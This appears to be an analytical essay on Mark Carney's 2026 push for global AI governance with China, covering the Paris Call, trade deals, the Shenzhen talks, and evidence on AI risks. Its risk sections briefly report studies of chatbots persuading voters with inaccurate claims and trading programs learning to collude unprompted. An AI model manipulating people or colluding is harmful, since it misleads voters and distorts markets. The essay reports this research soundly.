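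The signatories made three sets of commitments:

| Subject | What they promised | How far it binds them |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format | No date, and no level of risk at which a developer must stop |
| Responsibility | Developers will disclose capabilities and known risks, support outside testing and be able to shut their models down | Outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
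| Alerts | Governments, researchers and companies will share information about serious incidents and build early warning systems | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

Some of this went further than earlier declarations. The shutdown commitment covers training and internal use, so it applies to unreleased models. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks. The signatories also acknowledged the danger that people could remove the safeguards from models anyone can download, but wanted to preserve the benefits of such models for research.

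The qualifications weaken these commitments considerably. A company can decide that outside testing is not "appropriate", and nobody has the authority to overrule it. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and passing on timely warnings, which is weaker than a duty to warn. They committed to ensuring "strict compliance" only with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Canada had set none that bound frontier developers, so this promise had no effect there yet.

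CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Stanciuc also notes that it has no shared risk limits and is missing several important signatures. China, Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, wrote that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments or how well they could work without the two leading countries.

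The criticism seems fair, though the Call could still be useful. If Anthropic and OpenAI publish results in the same format, outsiders can compare their models, and a company that refuses would have to explain why. But they may not do so. Even the signatories' governments published slightly different texts. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the matters on which participants agreed that results were urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. The Canadian page appeared about an hour before the French one and may come from an earlier draft, so the omission doesn't establish that Canada objected.

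Carney flew to China within a week of signing the Paris Call. He then suggested shared lessons and monitoring, which are close to the Call's alerts and common evaluations. His talks with Xi gave him a chance to raise such ideas with one of the two governments whose signatures the Call most needed.

### From the 2018 crisis to Gyeongju

He could do so because relations had recovered from a very low point. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, in Vancouver at the request of the United States, which wanted to try her for fraud. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and held them for almost three years. It released them in September 2021, hours after Meng reached a deal with American prosecutors and flew home.

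Relations stayed bad after that. Canada barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2022 and later held a public inquiry into foreign interference in its elections. China denies interfering. In October 2024 Ottawa put a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, and in 2025 China responded with tariffs on Canadian canola, peas, pork and seafood. During an election debate in April 2025, Carney called China the biggest threat to Canada's security.

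Pressure from the United States did much to change Canada's approach to China. President Trump imposed tariffs on Canadian goods and talked of making Canada the 51st state, so Carney wanted other export markets. He spoke with Premier Li Qiang soon after the election, met him in New York, and met Xi in Gyeongju on 31 October 2025. Carney and Xi agreed to resume exchanges and work on specific trade disputes. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi also wanted closer coordination at the UN and a "more just and equitable global governance system", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, and Carney replied that Canada and China "share similar views on international affairs".

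### Beijing, January 2026

Carney's visit to Beijing from 14 to 17 January 2026 was the first by a Canadian prime minister in eight years. The main results concerned trade. Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric vehicles at a tariff of 6.1 per cent, and expected China to cut its combined tariff on canola seed from 84 per cent to about 15 per cent by 1 March. Carney valued the restored farm and seafood exports at nearly C$3 billion.

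He and Xi also announced a strategic partnership with five parts: energy, trade, public safety, multilateralism and ties between people. "We are under no illusions: Canada and China do not agree on everything," Carney told reporters, according to the transcript in Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney forges a new partnership*. He called "a renewed engagement to global governance" the third pillar, citing climate, finance and economic stability as examples. At the start of his meeting with Xi, he had said the partnership would help improve a multilateral system under "great strain", BNN Bloomberg's *Canada, China enter new strategic partnership* reported.

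The joint statement does not mention AI, and neither do the titles of the eight documents the two sides signed, on subjects from policing to pet food and wooden buildings. The closest passage in the statement supports the central role of the UN and commits the two governments to "working to improve global governance". A new working group on finance and a promise to coordinate on reforming the international financial system suited Carney's background better than anything on technology.

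In the joint statement, Canada was careful not to endorse the Global Governance Initiative, a general programme for reforming international institutions that Xi had proposed in September 2025. It is separate from China's 2023 initiative on AI. The text that the Prime Minister of Canada published uses the phrase "Canada notes", which in diplomatic usage acknowledges a proposal without endorsing it. According to the Chinese readout of the same visit, Carney called the initiative "important". The joint statement is the better guide to what Canada accepted, because both governments negotiated it.

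AI was therefore a late addition to the relationship. The January agreements gave Carney regular contact with Beijing and a general commitment to improve global governance. He could raise AI under that commitment ten months later, but the agreements did not commit China to discuss it. The two countries had already signed several of the same AI declarations, including the one that closed the Paris summit in February 2025 (CNW 2025). They did so while still in a trade war, which suggests that such declarations require little of the governments that sign them.

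### Three sectors closed to Chinese investment

AI was one of the limits to the thaw. Robertson (2026) reports in *Commerce avec la Chine*, a Canadian Press article from Shenzhen, that Carney had previously named AI, critical minerals and defence as the three sectors closed to Chinese investment, but does not give the date or occasion. The list is not in the January joint statement or in Carney's remarks to reporters in Beijing, where he welcomed Chinese investment in clean energy, farming and consumer goods.

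The policy had precedents under the Investment Canada Act, which allows the cabinet to block or reverse foreign investments that could harm national security. Ottawa used the act in 2022 to make three Chinese companies sell their stakes in Canadian lithium firms, and the act's guidelines already listed AI as a sensitive technology. In other sectors, Ottawa was eager for foreign investment. Carney wanted C$1 trillion of investment in five years, and *Foreign investment could give investors a say in Canada’s critical infrastructure* (Brownell, 2026) reported in September that his government was courting investors from China, as well as the Gulf and the United States, for its investment summit.

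Canada could reasonably refuse Chinese investment in AI and still ask China for warnings about failed safeguards, although the refusal seems at odds with the AI partnership that the two governments announced in Shenzhen. Owning a company gives an investor influence over it and perhaps access to its data and technology, whereas a warning about a failed safeguard need not give away any of these. The restriction does suggest that cooperation would have limits. A detailed account of how someone broke a model's safeguards could help others break them, and a government that will not let Chinese companies buy into a Canadian AI firm is unlikely to send Beijing that sort of detail.

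### What Canada could bring, and what it lacked

Canada's clearest asset is its scientists. Bengio helps lead both international scientific reviews of AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of his work behind modern AI at the University of Toronto, has long warned of its dangers. Nichols notes that both men had been calling for measures like those in the Paris Call. Neither speaks for the government, which probably helps their credibility abroad.

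Canada also has working relations with both camps. It belongs to the G7 and the Five Eyes, has a new partnership with China, and has China's support for its offer to host APEC in 2029. Canada and China's cooperation in 2022, when their relations were worse, is an encouraging precedent. That December, a month after Xi publicly rebuked Trudeau at a G20 summit, China presided over a UN biodiversity conference in Montreal, which Canada hosted because of China's pandemic restrictions. Countries adopted a global framework at the conference, and Carney cited it in Beijing as a success for both Canada and China. However, the framework's targets are not enforceable, and China had no lead in a strategic technology to protect in those talks.

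Canada has little weight in the AI industry. Its best-known developer of large models, Cohere, signed the Paris Call but trails the leading American and Chinese companies. Because Canada has no frontier laboratory, it cannot offer access to one in exchange for access to other countries' laboratories. This may also make it a more acceptable convener, and Carney was the central banker of a middle-sized economy when he began his years at the Financial Stability Board. But Canada had large financial companies of its own to regulate.

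The gap in Canadian law is easier to fix, and it weakens Carney's case more. As of early November 2026, Canadian companies had no general duty to tell Ottawa if they lost control of an AI model. They had to report it only if another law applied, such as the one on privacy breaches.

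## Carney's meeting with Xi and his press conference, 17-18 November 2026

Carney arrived in Shenzhen on Monday 16 November 2026, mainly to discuss trade. ABC News' *Carney says Canada could turn to Chinese automakers if Trump trade talks* (2026) reports that he had just said Canada could turn to Chinese carmakers if its talks with President Trump failed to preserve an integrated North American car industry. One of Trump's advisers replied angrily to the remark, and reporters asked Carney about it on Wednesday 18 November, at the press conference where he warned about AI.

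Carney met Xi on the morning of Tuesday 17 November. Some Canadian reports are dated 16 November because Shenzhen is 13 hours ahead of Ottawa. Robertson (2026), in *Carney meets with Chinese President Xi in Shenzhen, China*, first reported the meeting for the Canadian Press at 9.38 pm on Monday, Eastern time, which was 10.38 am on Tuesday in Shenzhen.

The leaders began with short public remarks. "Much has been achieved since my visit," Carney said, referring to his trip to Beijing in January. Canadian trade data suggest that exports to China had risen 40 per cent since then, with increases in oil, canola and peas. Castillo of the Associated Press quotes Carney as saying that the steadier trade arrangement showed how the two countries could "work together more broadly, pragmatically, to solve problems". Carney then raised AI, among other problems, in private.

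### Pork and seafood for steel

Under the January agreement, China improved market access for Canadian goods such as canola meal and crab, and Canada did the same for Chinese steel and aluminium. These terms were due to expire at the end of 2026. Earlier in November the two governments extended them until late 2028, and in Shenzhen they expanded them.

According to the Canadian Prime Minister's news release, China will give tariff relief to roughly another C$400 million of Canadian exports. The relief covers C$116 million of frozen pork cuts and C$285 million of fish and seafood, including shrimp, sea cucumber, Greenland halibut and geoduck, a large clam. Robertson reports that China had been charging a 25 per cent tariff on the pork and the shrimp. China also agreed to open its market to Canadian fava beans, chickpeas and lentils, and the two sides hoped to settle terms for pet food and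 wild aquatic products by the end of the year.

Canada's main concession was on steel and aluminium. It already waives an extra duty on some Chinese products made of these metals, and it will extend the waiver for two more years and add 32 items, 23 of steel and nine of aluminium. Ottawa chose goods that Canadian producers don't make or can't make enough of, so the concession should do domestic mills little harm.

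Canada will also send a large trade mission to China in 2027, and the two countries will hold a "year of e-commerce". Air Canada will fly from Vancouver to Guangzhou from May 2027. The Canadian government will spend C$850,000 on scholarships for 850 students at Chinese universities. AI does not appear in the release's list of announcements.

One item on the list was Canada's promise of C$8 million to the China Council for International Cooperation on Environment and Development, in which Chinese and foreign experts advise China's government. The council would make a useful model for AI, though nobody seems to have presented it that way. Canada has helped to pay for it since China founded it in 1992. Its work continued through the worst years of the two countries' relationship, and in August 2023 Canada's environment minister flew to Beijing for its annual meeting. The council cannot make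 either government do anything, but it has members, a budget and a reason to meet every year. The leaders announced nothing similar for AI.

### AI in the two readouts

Canada and China each published a readout of the meeting, separate from the Canadian news release. Both readouts mention AI, but their accounts of the subject overlap very little.

| | Canadian readout, as EconoTimes summarised it | Chinese readout |
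|---|---|---|
| Who raises AI | Both leaders | Carney alone |
| How AI appears | As a technology with potential and risks | As one field in a list of fields for closer cooperation |
| Safety | Both leaders backed safe, responsible development through international cooperation and dialogue | No mention |
| Global AI governance | The two leaders would strengthen cooperation on it | No mention; Xi called for a fairer "global governance system" in general |
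| Organising body | None | None |
| Timetable | None | None |

The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets out four points that Xi proposed for the relationship: more political trust, wider economic cooperation, more contact between the two peoples, and closer coordination in support of the United Nations and the multilateral trading system. AI could have come under at least two of these, but Xi did not name it in either. Under the economy, he listed the green economy, e-commerce and the digital economy as "emerging areas", and under contact between peoples he mentioned science and technology. The ministry also says Carney offered to "share experience in governance", which is almost certainly a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy for governments exchanging views on how to run a country, rather than a reference to AI governance.

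Disagreement probably doesn't explain China's silence, since its government had its own organisation for governing AI, WAICO, which Canada had not joined. Writing that Xi welcomed a Canadian model would have implied that the world needed something besides WAICO. Chinese officials may also not have given the matter much thought. Readouts of Xi's meetings follow a fixed pattern, and Xinhua's report of this one is a slightly shortened version of the readout.

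The Canadian lines on AI also need some caution, because EconoTimes summarised them instead of quoting them, and such summaries can be wrong. For example, Caruso-Moro (2026), in *Are u really threatening to play China off the U.S.?*, a report for the Canadian broadcaster CTV, cited a readout for the claim that more than 90 per cent of trade between Canada and China was now on reduced tariffs. The news release from the Prime Minister of Canada makes a smaller claim, that Canada had restored market access for more than 90 per cent of the trade that tariff action had previously affected, worth nearly C$7.5 billion. EconoTimes may well have summarised the AI passage correctly, and it notes the missing body and timetable, but a single verb in its summary is weak evidence of the original wording.

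Carney's description of the talks is more modest than his government's readout. He told reporters that he had shared Canada's view with Xi, but he did not claim, in the remarks that the Canadian Press and EconoTimes reported, that Xi had accepted it. Xi may have agreed, or he may only have listened politely. The Canadian readout suggests that Xi went along with the general language about safety and cooperation, which would have required no new concession because China had signed similar language at Bletchley in 2023.

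### What the AI partnership contains

Robertson wrote in the French-language report of the press conference that Ottawa and Beijing had unveiled a partnership on AI. In the published accounts, this partnership consists of the promises in the Canadian readout to support safe and responsible development and to cooperate more closely on global governance. The accounts mention no money, joint project, official in charge or date for a first meeting.

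"Partnership" therefore overstates the promise on AI. Canada's arrangement with Britain is backed by two institutes and commits them to regular exchanges, and its trade deal with China names products and expiry dates. If China broke the pork terms, a Canadian exporter would find out at customs, but it is hard to think of anything either government could do, or fail to do, that would clearly break the AI promise.

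The two readouts also allow different interpretations of the partnership's purpose. The Chinese readout lists AI among commercial fields, so a reader in Beijing might expect joint research or business deals. Carney seems to have wanted to correct that impression. According to Robertson, he said on the Wednesday that the discussions with China had been mostly about guarding against economic and biosecurity risks. This is the most informative public statement about the partnership's content, and it suggests a focus on safety.

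### The press conference

Carney spoke to reporters on Wednesday 18 November, after his speech to the APEC business summit. Neither the Canadian Press nor EconoTimes reports the question that led him to AI. Robertson introduces his remarks right after noting that AI was one of three sectors Carney had closed to Chinese investment, so a reporter probably asked how a partnership could fit with that restriction.

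Carney began his three-part reply with a warning that the absence of global governance of AI is "an enormous risk". EconoTimes, relaying the Guardian, also quotes him as saying it was "past time" to develop frameworks for governing AI. He had signed the Paris Call nine days earlier, so he presumably meant the absence of rules that both the United States and China accept and that somebody can check. "Past time" fits that reading because it implies that governments have talked long enough.

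He then named the dangers, which Euronews lists as economic, biohazard and democratic risks, and risks to human dignity. The reports do not explain any of the four. "Economic" might cover lost jobs, a financial crash or an attack on the payments system, any of which a former central banker could have had in mind, and "human dignity" is even broader.

Robertson's account of what Carney had mostly discussed with China mentions only two of the four dangers, the economic and the biological. A short news report may simply have left out the others, but it would make sense if Carney had kept to dangers that both governments recognise. An engineered outbreak would threaten both countries, and neither wants a financial panic caused by AI. They have no common starting point on democracy, especially after their dispute over interference in Canadian elections.

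Last, by Robertson's account, Carney said he had used his talks with Xi to share Canada's view of a model for putting global governance in place. He gave no details of the model in the remarks Robertson reports. The most likely candidate is the "technology stability" body he had suggested in September. Xi's officials would have needed little explanation of it, because he wanted to model it on the Financial Stability Board, to which China and the United States both belong. The board has a record of getting both countries to examine a shared risk, and few other institutions with such a record deal with anything as technical.

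That day Carney also presented Shenzhen as a lesson for Canada. Its growth from a fishing village into a high-tech megacity showed, in his view, what a country can do if it cuts red tape and builds faster. This praise is compatible with his warning about AI, because a government can speed up permits for railways and still want to know when an AI system has escaped its operators' control. Still, an opponent of AI rules could quote the praise against him. He made both remarks within hours of each other, and the headline on Robertson's report was about trade.

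### The two starting points

According to EconoTimes, the news agency AFP reported that Carney had proposed developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from AI incidents as starting points for cooperation. This is a paraphrase of a paraphrase, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what he said.

Carney spoke of developing ways to monitor AI, which would require less of governments than monitoring it. Countries could begin by agreeing on what to measure and how, and put off deciding who gets to inspect whose laboratories. His wording also implies that the tools are not ready. The phrase "starting points" presents the two items as the beginning of a longer list and leaves room for stricter measures later.

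The suggestion is also smaller than what his government had been asking for. Both versions of the plan that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, described that autumn covered the release of new models, but as far as the reports show, Carney did not mention release in Shenzhen. He may have been choosing the easiest steps for an audience that included China. A cautious first request makes sense, since China is unlikely to let foreigners test its unreleased models and the US government opposes any global governance of AI.

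The reports do not say whether Carney had in mind the 21 APEC economies, the G20, the whole UN or only the countries willing to join. They also do not say whether the arrangement would be a treaty or a voluntary practice, who would run it, or what would count as an incident. It is unclear whether companies would have to report incidents or governments would pass on what they happened to hear.

Some of this vagueness was probably deliberate, since naming any organiser would have lost Carney support. Choosing the G7 would have excluded his host, choosing WAICO or the UN would have put off Washington, and APEC is not equipped for such work. Carney avoided an early refusal by naming none of them, but he also gave Xi and the other leaders nothing definite to accept.

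The same visit produced financial cooperation through which the work could begin, although the reports do not connect it with AI. The leaders endorsed the results of a second economic and financial dialogue between their countries, which, according to the Prime Minister of Canada, include practical cooperation between regulators and monetary authorities. EconoTimes also reported that the two central banks had renewed their currency-swap arrangement, under which each can obtain the other's currency. Officials who already meet to discuss banks could share information about an AI system that had disrupted trading or payments, but they would be poorly placed to deal with a biological threat.

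### Closed sectors and foreign interference

Carney said Canada tries to be clear with China that some parts of the Canadian economy are open to Chinese investors and others are not. Before the meeting, he had told reporters that there were "clear guardrails" around what was on the table. Robertson reports that Carney presented these limits as protection against both foreign interference and harmful consequences from the United States. The limits are therefore meant partly to keep Canada's largest trading partner from retaliating.

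This answer deals with the apparent contradiction well enough as long as the AI partnership is limited to talks about safety. It would no longer do so if the partnership grew to include joint research or shared computing, which the Chinese wording would allow.

He also said that, as a more general principle, Canada calibrates its commercial relationships according to the values it shares with each country, and he cited the European Union, where the press is free, in contrast to some other regions. He added that Canada's trade with China remained fairly modest compared with that of many other countries. The principle is reasonable for trade but would be a mistake for AI safety. Canada can already learn about a failure in a British or French laboratory from its allies or the newspapers. It is much less likely to hear about one in China, where the press is not free to report it, so an official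 warning would be most useful from China, even though the two countries share fewer values.

Carney had less to report on interference. Before leaving Canada, he had said he would raise the subject with Xi. The Canadian news release on the talks covers cooperation between border and customs officers against narcotics but does not mention interference. The Chinese readout does not mention it either, unless its line about managing "differences and disagreements" refers to it. When asked about the relationship on the Wednesday, Carney said that after the diplomatic crisis of 2018, his government had first tried to stabilise relations and was now opening them up step by step.

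Whether he kept his promise matters for the AI proposal because incident sharing depends on each side believing that the other will report things that embarrass it. If Canada and China cannot mention an old dispute about interference in a public account of a meeting, even as a disagreement, neither seems likely to disclose that it lost control of one of its own AI systems.

### Navarro's "memo" and Carney's answer

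The loudest criticism came from Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser. On 17 November he posted on X what he called a memo to Carney. "Are u really threatening to play China off the U.S.?" he asked, and called the idea "offensive in the extreme". He warned that China was going to "eat Canada alive" and added that "Vancouver is not BC, its PRC", meaning that the city belonged to the People's Republic of China rather than British Columbia. Pete Hoekstra, the American ambassador to Canada, shared the post.

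As Caruso-Moro reports, Navarro was responding to the Associated Press story about Chinese carmakers, not to anything about AI. The story had appeared before Carney met Xi.

When reporters asked Carney about the attack, he pointed out that Canada's trade with China, unlike America's, did not involve advanced technology. This was a fair point, because in December 2025 Trump had agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI processor, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Canada was selling pork, canola and clams. Washington was tightening its chip rules again that week, but no Canadian export did nearly as much for Chinese AI as those processors could.

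The answer works less well for what Canada buys, and there was a serious concern behind Navarro's crude language. The January deal lets in Chinese electric cars under an annual cap, which Castillo notes will rise over time. Modern electric cars are full of cameras, sensors and software, which the United States considers a security problem. A US rule from January 2025 bars Chinese software from connected cars, beginning with the 2027 model year. Carney had also just threatened to bring in Chinese carmakers, who would bring their technology with them.

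Carney told reporters that Canada's dealings with China avoided advanced technology. He would hardly have said this if he had just agreed to exchange AI models or chips, so his reply is one more reason to think he saw the AI partnership as a discussion of risks.

Richardson (2026) reported in *CTV News in China* that Carney met Trump in Shenzhen the same day. They discussed a possible new trade agreement, according to Percival (2026) in *Canada calls Trump advisor pathetic over cheating comments*. Neither reporter mentions AI. Carney badly needed the agreement because the Trump administration was threatening to raise tariffs on Canadian vehicles and parts from 25 to 50 per cent in January.

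Navarro continued his attacks on 19 November, accusing Ottawa of "arrogance and dishonesty" on trade and comparing Canada to a high-school basketball team taking on the New York Knicks. In a separate interview clip he said, "Canada cheats us." That day Dominic LeBlanc, the Canadian minister handling trade with the United States, acknowledged that Canada was still struggling to get acceptable terms.

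Navarro never objects to the AI partnership in the reports of these attacks, and he may not have known about it. He caused trouble for Carney's proposal indirectly, because any arrangement for monitoring AI needs the Americans, and Carney, who was trying to save Canada's car factories by January, had good reason to avoid a second argument with Trump.

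## The evidence for the risks Carney named

In Shenzhen, Carney said AI poses economic, biological and democratic dangers and threatens human dignity. Reports of his remarks include no evidence for these risks. Researchers have run very large experiments on political persuasion and a few careful ones on biology. The economic evidence is mostly payroll records, simulations and one near miss. Harm to dignity is the hardest to measure, partly because people disagree about what "dignity" means.

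### Jobs

AI could damage an economy by replacing workers faster than new jobs appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, reviewed research published before December 2025 and found no effect on total employment. It did find signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think employment and wages could fall a lot.

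The best-known evidence about young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Using records from ADP, a large American payroll company, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no significant effect on pay or hours. They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out an average change of more than 1 per cent in either measure.

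Both results may be right, because an employer can stop hiring beginners and leave existing staff alone. But both sets of data are from before 2026, and models could do far less then. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that call centres worldwide employed 5.3 per cent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but that does not prove that chatbots caused the fall. Meanwhile, the Philippine industry association says its call centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

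### Markets and shared software

The Financial Stability Board, Carney's old organisation, described in November 2024 how AI could unsettle finance. Many banks and funds might come to depend on the same few suppliers of models and computing power, or trade on such similar models that they all sell at once. These risks are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, tested self-taught trading programs in a simulated market. The programs learned to avoid competing hard with one another and made excess profits, though nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. Real markets have human traders, supervisors and a much wider mix of strategies, so the simulation makes a mechanism credible but does not show how likely a crash is.

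The near miss involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to TNW, security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing the code with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had heard of no mass exploitation.

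AI arguably improved security in this case, because the people who found the flaws reported them. But a criminal group that had run the same audit a month earlier could have attacked a large part of the web before defenders knew about the flaws. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they think it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from this ability.

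### Biosecurity

The worst case is that AI helps someone start an epidemic they could not have started otherwise. Specialists call the extra ability AI gives a person "uplift" and usually measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

Bengio and colleagues found plenty of worrying knowledge in the models. In one test, an OpenAI model from 2025 did better than 94 per cent of specialists at working out what had gone wrong in virology experiments. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that a model would help. Bengio and colleagues also warn that specialised AI tools for biology have less protection than chatbots. In a survey of 375 such tools, only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

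*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can use this knowledge by giving 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts without AI for four of the eight sets of problems, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of those four. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

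Laboratory work gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading models without the usual safety filters. The other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the making of a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

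This is the best reason to doubt the danger. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and participants with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all their data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

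The models in the trial are also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. On one of the hardest tasks, about half of those who ordered materials then used a plan that could not have worked, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. That is a high rate for beginners, and it suggests that poor manual skill was a smaller obstacle than the headline figures imply. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

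Some of the same scientists go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They are at SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, so they have reason to look hard at worst cases. Still, trials with novices may test the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than a novice, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

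The rest of the evidence is uneven. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies since 2023 with human participants on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several had between eight and 30 participants, and their findings range from no detectable help to a 2.5-fold improvement. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, examines how far all such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. A test score does not measure how many people want to cause an outbreak, or how many of them could get the materials.

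My reading would be that the danger is real but poorly measured.

Biology is the strongest of Carney's four examples, despite the mixed trial results, because even a small chance of a pandemic deserves attention.

### Democracy

AI could harm elections in two main ways. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could use it to change how people vote, and campaigns or foreign governments could use AI to produce propaganda cheaply.

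The experiments on the first danger include one on Carney's own election. In December 2025, *Nature* published a study in which people talked with a chatbot instructed to support one candidate. During the 2025 Canadian campaign, the chatbot argued for either Carney or the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief by Lin, the study's lead author, reports that one in 11 voters who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot switched their stated preference to him, and one in 13 who talked with the pro-Poilievre chatbot switched to Poilievre. The conversations lasted six to ten minutes.

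The effect was smaller in the American part of the study. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, notes that this is still more than the average political advertisement achieves, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The study also covered Poland, and in all three countries chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right.

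Inaccuracy may be a general problem with persuasive AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false.

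*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more. Its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, so that advantage seems to come from volume and speed.

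People in all these experiments had agreed to have the conversation, and those in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, but it had little effect on their views. In everyday use the subject may seldom come up, and a chatbot cannot force people to discuss politics, so Velez thinks survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. This is the most serious challenge to the alarming results, although it does not show what happens when voters ask a chatbot whom to vote for.

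There is more evidence that people use AI for propaganda than that the propaganda works. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention. The more successful parts of the campaigns relied on old methods, such as front organisations and false identities. This account comes from OpenAI, whose product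 the operators used.

Domestic campaigns used AI on a much larger scale. Nieman Lab reported that groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 American midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 per cent of which did not disclose it. Some only replaced stock footage, while others showed candidates saying things they had never said. The spending shows that campaigns thought AI was useful, but not how many votes the advertisements changed.

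### Human dignity

Neither Euronews nor EconoTimes explains what Carney meant by human dignity. He may have been thinking of sexual images made of people without their consent, machines making decisions about people's lives, or work losing its meaning. He may also have borrowed the phrase from Pope Leo XIV, though this is only a guess. Leo said in May 2025 that AI posed new challenges for the defence of "human dignity, justice and labour", and Carney, a Catholic, attended his inaugural mass that month.

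There is evidence for some of these harms. Bengio and colleagues say the misuse of AI to make fake intimate images is well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common it is. They also report early signs that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show patterns of greater loneliness and less contact with other people. The apps may not be the cause, since lonely people may be more likely to seek them out.

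Dignity is also a difficult basis for common rules because governments can all endorse the word but mean different things by it. They all endorsed it in UNESCO's declaration on the human genome.

### From risky AI to missing global rules

Even if all four dangers are serious, the absence of global governance is an enormous risk only if national rules would leave much of the danger in place and an international arrangement would remove it.

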